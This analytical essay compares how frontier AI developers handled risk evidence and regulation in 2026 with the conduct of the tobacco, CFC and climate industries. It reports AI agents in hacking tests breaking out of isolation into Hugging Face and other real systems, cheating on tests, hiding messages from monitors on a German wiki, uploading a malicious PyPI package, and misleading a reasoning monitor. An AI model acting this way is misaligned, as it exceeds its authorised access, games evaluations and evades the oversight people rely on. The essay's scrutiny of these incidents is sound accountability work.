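Developers supply much of the public evidence on how dangerous frontier AI is, which consists of test results, incidents, measurements and models. The largest disclosure of 2026 was OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running software themselves. The agents broke out of their isolated test computers and into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data.

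The agents were trying to cheat on the test. They communicated by leaving messages in an internal store of software packages. Of the problems they discussed, 93 per cent were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved, which made up about 22 per cent of the test's 898 problems.

OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and published facts that reflected badly on the company. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using the message store and agents reaching the internet. OpenAI had software that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags bad behaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

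Nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the breach, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Versions of its model Claude had broken into real organisations during hacking tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. On 9 September Anthropic published a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, with a fourth case from January that its first search had missed. Staff then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

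In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

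Researchers reran the model from several points in that record, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model barely changed its behaviour and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning was biased towards treating the targets as fake, and that it would risk real harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models.

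Anthropic published its finding and the full record of the worst incident, whereas the Global Climate Coalition's science committee had cut an inconvenient section from its primer. Anthropic also admitted that one of its new monitors would have missed that incident, because the model's written reasoning misled the monitor too. But Anthropic's staff chose which records to search and used Claude for part of the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, should provide an outside check. It has an initial eight-week agreement and access to records beyond the period of the incidents.

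Counts of published incidents are a poor guide to which company's models are more dangerous, because a company that publishes nothing would not appear in them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI.

OpenAI wrote in August that its Astra models "may have cyber-critical capabilities". It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that both had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating. No CFC producer or oil company gave its product such a rating, though a high risk rating for an AI model also advertises how capable it is.

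### What came out late

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set up a public page of cases in which its agents had misbehaved. The page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026). In one case from June, an agent got round a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, although it repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader did not consistently mark this down, so training could have rewarded it.

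Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later. Forlini dates the earliest to January, but *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) lists one from the previous October. A company that discovers an incident late has poor monitoring, but it is withholding evidence only if it knows about the incident and stays silent.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned |
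|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July, though a team had seen warning signs in May | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | From mid-May, for about two months | Weeks before it became public | Early September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI model spends from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
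| Claude breaks into outside systems (Anthropic's fourth case) | January | August | 9 September |

Information Age reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government learned of it only in September. OpenAI had not told Forlini which government ran the hospital website, so the Medicare and hospital breaches may be the same one.

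The clearest case of withheld evidence involves DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to it, exchanging ways to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but that denial does not cover executives.

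Outsiders can't check the employees' account, but OpenAI has confirmed that it chose not to disclose the incident. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's reason, that the episode was "similar to the ones we'd shared". A company need not announce every repetition of a known fault, but a few days later Fortune (2026) reported that the Hugging Face incident was still the only agent attack OpenAI had described in detail. Two members of Congress had also asked OpenAI whether there were similar cases, and one, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

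No American law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki incident, but would not say when. On 16 September OpenAI promised to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases can take longer, and the promise is voluntary.

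### Four ways to manage risk evidence

Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals to classify the ways a company can impede outsiders' understanding of risk. A company can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust the results, or avoid recognising a risk. The evidence that frontier AI developers do these things varies considerably in strength.

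OpenAI influenced the research on its own breach by setting the terms. It invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study the Hugging Face incident. They had a few days on site and could examine only about a week of activity. Their remit excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. The terms are well documented, but the reason for them is not. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the companies' goodwill for future access, so they may hold back without being asked.

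In an older example, Reuters reported that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares technology companies' influence on universities with that of tobacco companies, cites the report. Reuters based the report on documents, which makes it better evidence of intent than anything known about the terms of the METR review.

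The wiki is the strongest example of a company controlling who sees the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a weaker one. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened them, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Accurate reports can also be selective. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminal and other malicious uses of Claude that the company caught and stopped, so it can't show how many the company missed.

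Developers can also shape how people interpret an incident. When a Meta model got into another company's systems during a test, Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for leaving the internet connection open, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic traced three of its cases to the same mistake. The open connection explains how the models got online, but not what they did there. Anthropic's first account also left that unexplained, though its later correction makes an intent to mislead less likely. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, had accused the company of rewriting the history of its approach to AI safety. His accusation is one former employee's interpretation of a public document.

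The evidence that developers avoid recognising risks is the weakest, since they acknowledge the general danger more openly than any earlier industry did. OpenAI's leaders did not grasp what one of its teams had seen in May, but this looks like poor communication rather than avoidance. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which watched for catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written summary of press reports. Moving the work does not prove that OpenAI does less of it. Casper and colleagues quote general legal advice that companies should be careful about putting dangers in writing, but they cite no AI developer that has followed it.

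Historians have far more material on the older industries. Researchers using *INDRA* (2026), an AI tool for searching industry archives, found 2,936 documents about the "College of Tobacco Knowledge", a course at which the cigarette companies' lobby trained employees and allies. No comparable archive exists for frontier AI. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own posts, reporters' unnamed sources and a few independent investigations. Nobody has published an internal memorandum showing that a developer privately accepted a danger it publicly denied, but without an archive this is weak evidence that none exists.

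### People in the industry who dispute the evidence

Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that had 42 people lobbying on AI issues in 2025. He argued in 2024 that governments should go beyond existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. He thought the discussion still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". Asking about marginal risk is sensible, but his description of the evidence is out of date, because AI agents broke into real companies in 2026. Those incidents do not show how much danger AI adds to what human hackers already do.

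Seventeen researchers made a related argument in the 2024 paper *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They included Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs. The group did not deny the risks, but wrote that evidence of a risk should meet a "high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. This requirement resembles the "positive burden of proof" that the CFC producers wanted in 1976.

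Casper and colleagues found that five of the article's 17 authors, including Pineau and Li, had ties to companies that it did not list. A later note acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. The omission was a fault, but it is weak evidence of an industry campaign. Casper and colleagues identified no such ties for the other twelve, and the article also called for incident reporting and monitoring, which would produce evidence that companies might not like.

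Other critics accept that the incidents happened but dispute what they mean. Many security experts told Fried and Sabin that basic precautions could have prevented a lot of them. The companies partly agree. OpenAI found its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and controls it uses for ordinary customers. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test computers had been offline. But better isolation would not have changed how Mythos 5 behaved once online, and Anthropic's reruns suggest the model itself was part of the problem.

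*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) attributes some of the doubt about AI risk to researchers and executives whose livelihoods depend on AI, and compares them with the oil companies. Other critics think the warnings about AI risk serve the interests of AI companies.

### Whether warnings of extinction serve the companies

The fullest recent version of this argument is *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), by the head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making. Kayser-Bril argues that cigarette companies cast doubt on harm that had already happened, while AI executives do the reverse and draw attention to harm that has not. He thinks this makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes the companies seem the only people able to control such a dangerous technology.

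His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new language models, but none of them paused. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts the executives planned this in a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that they saw how well the message worked.

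There are several answers to this. Europe adopted the AI Act anyway, and it requires the developers of the most powerful models, whose executives gave the warnings, to report serious incidents. Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google, and others with no AI company to protect have given similar warnings. Whatever the executives' motives, outsiders can also confirm some of the dangers the companies now describe. Hugging Face announced the break-in before OpenAI did. The UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in the institute's own tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

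Kayser-Bril could be right about the effect of the warnings even if the people giving them are sincere. Legislators have limited time, and a debate about extinction can leave less for one about deepfakes. He also points out that technology companies still use the older method of contesting the evidence when it suits them. In a March 2026 trial over whether Meta's and YouTube's products were addictive, the companies' experts argued that the evidence was too weak to blame them.

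A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its statements. According to an interview with Altman quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold, and had earlier paused the training of Astra for two weeks. These delays set it back against its rivals, though less than accepting binding limits would, and it could hardly have carried on unchanged after its agents had hacked another company.

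### How much evidence to demand before regulating

When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues agree that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing evidence. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by making them register large models, admit outside assessors or report incidents.

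They listed 15 such measures and checked which governments had them in February 2025. The European Union had nine in full and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety. Of the seven governments compared, only the European Union had a law requiring developers to report incidents. American regulators therefore had no general right to be told about incidents like those of 2026.

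Governments could fly an aircraft into the ozone hole to study CFC damage without asking DuPont, but the most capable AI models are often unreleased, and outsiders can test them only with the developer's permission. A developer that asks for stronger evidence while refusing access is asking for evidence that only it can supply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar point about fossil fuel companies, suggesting that independent risk assessment could have rewarded those that innovated responsibly.

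Casper and colleagues are less persuasive when they compare rhetoric. They print three unattributed quotations, from a doctor testifying on tobacco in 1965, Fred Singer on climate in 1990, and members of Congress on AI in 2024, and ask readers to guess who said which. The quotations sound alike, but that doesn't show whether the members of Congress doubted in good faith.

Developers may object that process rules are burdensome and will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that the large companies have already promised to do much of this work, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. A more serious problem is that collecting evidence can replace acting on it, as happened with the ten-year acid rain programme under Reagan. Casper and colleagues do not say how much evidence would justify a substantive rule.

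The International AI Safety Report, which scientists write for governments, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Rules adopted early may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprepared. An earlier edition, quoted by Casper and colleagues, also warned that the settings in which researchers study AI always differ from those in which people use it. For example, before 2026 Anthropic had never run a hacking test that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted targets, so it could not know how Mythos 5 would behave in one.

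The evidence a process rule yields depends on its details. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' trade association, wants channels for sharing risk information and reporting incidents to be "precisely scoped and tailored to specific impacts and outcomes". Precise rules spare regulators many trivial reports, but they also leave gaps. OpenAI had signed a European code of practice with deadlines for reporting incidents, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, those deadlines did not cover an event like the one on the German wiki.

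## What frontier AI developers do about binding controls

The European code of practice that OpenAI signed gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies in 27 countries and reaches American companies because they sell their models there. It is an international control in the same sense as the 1988 directive on power stations, but it sets no caps, including on how capable a model may be. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

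The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened the first treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Governments that ratify it promise to keep their own use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each government chooses how. The treaty sets no limits on training and provides for no inspectors. The United States signed it, but signing commits it to little without ratification.

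Washington and Beijing also have a new hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Anthropic's chief executive credits to the White House (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The hotline lets them share information but sets no limits. The Vienna Convention was a similar first step on ozone.

### The European code and the Commission's questions

The European Commission published the code in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it, though Google warned that the code and the Act might slow AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

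Kaplan's complaint would apply even if every finding about AI risk were true, so he was not contesting evidence. Meta also remained bound by the Act and gave up only the simplest way to show that it complied. xAI accepted the chapter on catastrophic risk but not those on copyright and transparency, so it apparently objected least to the safety rules.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, just after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that its AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. The companies replied, and the Commission was still assessing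 their answers on 6 December, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). It could open formal investigations that month, and fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as the first test of the law's limits.

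The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the events on Hugging Face's servers probably do not count as such testing. The Act defines it as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to collect data, and both companies meant to keep their agents in isolation. The Commission has a better argument under the Act's duties for the most powerful models, which require developers to reduce risks, including those arising from a model's development. A developer could answer that this duty begins only when the model goes on sale. If that answer prevails, the law would not cover the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened.

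The Council of Europe's negotiators dealt with this problem more directly. Their treaty also leaves out research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights.

### Inspectors, pauses and a slower pace

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues wrote on OpenAI's website that the most capable AI projects would probably need an international authority like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They suggested it could enforce an agreed annual limit on the growth of AI capability. That month Altman also asked the Senate to create an agency to license powerful models. In October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the world should begin with an expert body like the IPCC and might later need inspectors.

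By 2025 OpenAI had moved away from its 2023 support for an inspectorate and licensing. In March it asked the White House to override state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous for America's lead. DuPont had moved in the opposite direction, from opposing a binding control to supporting one. But in 2023 no government was close to creating an inspectorate or a licence, so OpenAI gave up very little by supporting them.

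By September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for mandatory safety rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk also responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal to slow AI development.

Anthropic's position has moved towards stricter rules. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, explains that the company at first asked only for transparency because a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. The essay proposes regulating models like aircraft, with compulsory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

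By September, Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps, which need not happen in order. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law was an obstacle. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

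He still rejects a pause. He thinks the 2023 calls for one made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, and he compares a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In November he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states might get ahead, that the benefits are large and that AI can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

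| Developer | 2023 | 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Inspectors, licences and perhaps a cap on yearly progress | Against approval before release, for overriding state laws | Mandatory safety rules with outside enforcement |
| Anthropic | Saw little use in a pause | Transparency laws | Compulsory testing, power to block releases, slower pace, no pause |
| Google DeepMind | Expert body first, perhaps inspectors later | Signed the European code with reservations | Signed the White House accord |
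| Meta | Voluntary promises to the White House | Refused the European code | Signed the White House accord |
| xAI | Musk signed the call for a six-month pause | Signed only the code's safety chapter | Signed the accord, Musk welcomed the plan to slow down |

All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. President Trump called the one-page text "morally binding", so no court can enforce it. The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's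 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord resembles the voluntary climate plan of 1993, which suited the Global Climate Coalition. But at least one of the accord's signatories publicly asked for binding law in 2026, which no member of the coalition is known to have done in 1993.

Anthropic has also imposed some limits on itself. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. This gap is what one would expect from a company that would lose customers by acting alone.

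Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow, and argues that the industry should not police itself. A limit on the speed of progress could help whichever company is ahead when it begins. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". His company would therefore lose little commercially, as was meant to be the case for DuPont under the treaty on CFCs, but it can still be a good proposal. Someone who does not work for the leading company would need to set the rules.

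### The bill that Anthropic wrote

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Anthropic confirmed it was genuine. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), summarising Politico). Outside evaluators would test the developers and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

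Most criticism of Anthropic's bill came from people who usually share the company's goals. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already in Congress. Both relied on outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft let them certify themselves, and a lawyer he quotes expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not tell it to weigh the harm of leaving the model on sale.

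Amodei's own warnings show how hard the bill's test was to meet. A month earlier he had written that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. That is far above the $1 billion threshold, but a danger half a year away is not obviously "imminent", and the Hugging Face attack itself did minimal economic damage. The government might therefore have been unable to act on the danger that the bill's sponsor had just described. The CFC producers' "positive burden of proof" was a similar demand.

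Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. The Trump administration had been hostile to it, and Amodei's June essay asked for protection against "political favoritism". Hashim accepts that the draft reads as if a company defending itself against a capricious government wrote it. He also thinks the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

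Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put the June proposal into legal language, and that the company had not worked out how to do the same for Amodei's newer ideas about pace. He admitted that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that an opening offer becomes the template or anchor for everyone else, so a company that asks for little has already made a concession.

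Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Parekh writes that Amodei now wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could add to. The October draft would have overridden the states' frontier AI laws, including the three that Anthropic had helped to pass. The change could be explained by the criticism or by the election in between, which gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress.

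### State laws and Congress

Much of the AI industry argues for one national rule instead of separate state rules, as the CFC producers did when states began to ban CFC spray cans. The argument is reasonable if the national rule is adequate. The 1978 federal ban on CFC sprays was stricter than what most states had done. But a weak federal law that overrides stronger state laws would reduce regulation overall.

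Tanglis and O'Grady recount that Trump issued an executive order in 2025 to discourage state AI laws after an attempt in Congress had failed. His White House later proposed a national framework that would override those laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress has not enacted the framework.

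In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, circulated a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft became the FRONTIER Act, and by December Trahan had revised it so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, according to the newsletter Transformer. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would go further by requiring approval before developers release an advanced model, a requirement Altman opposed in 2025.

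Federal law also affects what American diplomats can offer abroad. The United States could not make Canada any promises on sulphur emissions until Congress had limited them at home. A company that helps to stop a domestic law may therefore also delay a future treaty.

### Money in the midterm elections

American law lets super PACs spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two AI super PAC networks dominated in 2026. Leading the Future drew much of its money from an OpenAI executive and OpenAI investors. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Public First took the other side, with $20 million from Anthropic. A few firms in the earlier industries resigned from their industry's lobby groups, but none is known to have funded a rival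 campaign on this scale.

Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked the spending for the Intercept. According to a summary of his findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of this, $21.3 million went on a single candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. Bores, who lost, told the Intercept that the money had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

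Leading the Future spent more cautiously in the autumn. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in hand. Only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The network also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The companies made it harder to see what the money had bought, but they were not front groups, because they did not pose as citizens' groups.

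Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so, and Republicans lost widely that year for other reasons. Bores's primary defeat is equally weak evidence that the money worked, since a primary depends on many things.

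The Global Climate Coalition recorded spending $8.3 million in eight years, about $17 million in today's money. The AI networks spent three times that in one season of primaries, but their total includes money on both sides.

Lobbying has grown as well. Tanglis and O'Grady counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That was 26 per cent of all federal lobbyists. The count includes anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in a filing even once, and software companies accounted for only about 30 per cent of the lobbyists. It measures interest in AI policy and does not record what the lobbyists asked for.

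### What 100 news stories can show

The study *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the bodies meant to oversee it. The legal article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know less than the firms. It adds that lawmakers can also invite capture by regulating in haste.

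Researchers at four universities searched 100 news stories for 27 established patterns of capture and found 249 instances, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The stories covered four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns included attempts to shape officials' views, chiefly by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and contentious interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law. The researchers also found former officials taking jobs with AI companies and retaliation against whistleblowers.

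The study shows that journalists have reported all these kinds of conduct, and it gives later researchers terms for them. It cannot show how common each kind is. Suppose companies give 10 speeches against red tape and hold 100 private meetings with officials, and reporters cover eight of the speeches and four of the meetings. A count of stories would make speeches look twice as common as meetings, even though there were ten times as many meetings.

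It is also hard to judge motive or effect from news stories. An executive who argues that a rule will stifle innovation may be right or sincerely wrong, and the printed words would be the same if the argument were insincere. The researchers did not establish that any attempt at capture succeeded, and one of them, Zeerak Talat of Edinburgh, said in Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'* (2026) that they could not draw a causal link between the attempts and the public's loss of influence. A comparison group would help, such as stories about charities or unions at the same four events, since they also try to influence what officials hear.

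Brulle also used press mentions for his history of the Global Climate Coalition, but he could check them against tax filings, testimony and internal papers. Nobody has comparable records for the AI companies.

### China and the exempt countries

The climate campaign's most effective argument was that Kyoto exempted developing countries. AI developers make a similar argument about China. Amodei argues against a pause partly on the grounds that authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association formed in 2025 to promote data centres, speaks of an "AI race against China". Its members include Meta, Microsoft and Google, as well as ExxonMobil and Duke Energy, whose predecessors Exxon and Duke Power took part in the Global Climate Coalition.

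The argument against acting alone may be stronger for AI than it was for carbon dioxide. If one country cuts its emissions, the world total falls unless the factories move abroad. With AI, much depends on how the rival responds. Suppose two companies in different countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of 19 per cent. If one stops and the other carries on as before, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if the other gains the first one's customers and hurries until its own risk is above 19 per cent, the total risk is higher than if neither had stopped. These numbers are invented and nobody has measured the real ones, so the example shows only that a unilateral pause can help or harm.

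As with the Kyoto exemptions, it matters whether an objector would sign an agreement once China did. Amodei opposes a pause for reasons that go beyond China, but he wants limits on the pace of AI development and asks the American government to seek coordination with Beijing. This puts his position closer to DuPont's than to the Global Climate Coalition's.

Amodei wants the talks to go ahead while the United States keeps its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with outsiders, but a country could escape the restriction by joining. Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it less reason to agree. Amodei could reply that the chips keep the United States ahead, and that China would not negotiate seriously with a country it had overtaken. Both sides of this dispute also have commercial interests. Nvidia's chief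 executive, Jensen Huang, who has taken the opposite side from Amodei all year, sells chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

### Beside the older industries

| Question | CFC producers | Electric utilities | Global Climate Coalition | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the evidence? | Universities and governments, though producers held output figures | Governments and academies, with large industry laboratories | Universities and governments | Mostly the developers, and outsiders often need their permission |
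| Do the firms deny the harm? | They called it unproven until 1986 | They disputed its cause and extent, later mainly the cost of cuts | It disputed the human share and the size of the warming | Their leaders warn of it, but some investors and researchers want stronger evidence |
| Main argument against controls | Wait for proof, protect jobs | Wait for research, high cost | High cost, developing countries exempt | China would get ahead, rules stifle innovation, state laws conflict |
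| Is there a substitute? | Yes for sprays, years away for refrigerators | Yes: scrubbers or low-sulphur coal | Not at a competitive price in the 1990s | None for the most capable models, though weaker ones do many tasks |
| Would a rule favour some firms? | Yes, those with substitutes | Yes, sellers of low-sulphur coal | Yes, sellers of gas and nuclear power | Probably the leaders and those able to afford testing |

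The case that the pattern is repeating rests mainly on the industry's conduct. A well-funded network tried to defeat a legislator because he had written an AI law. Companies signed promises that courts cannot enforce, while the industry's allies tried to override enforceable state laws. Anthropic, which asks for the most regulation, drafted a bill with a burden of proof similar to the one CFC producers argued for. On this reading, companies' warnings of catastrophe matter less than they seem, because a company can accept that a danger exists and still resist every specific rule to address it.

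The argument that AI differs in kind from the earlier cases begins with developers holding most of the evidence themselves. They therefore have less need to dispute other people's findings, and would gain more from controlling access than from manufacturing doubt. They have nevertheless published much that damages them. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but no oil company in the Global Climate Coalition is known to have told its shareholders anything similar in the 1990s.

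Some evidence counts against the more generous view of the companies. Basu, citing *The New York Times*, reports that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI accepted the danger in general but discounted specific warnings about its own product, which is a different fault from the public denials in the tobacco case.

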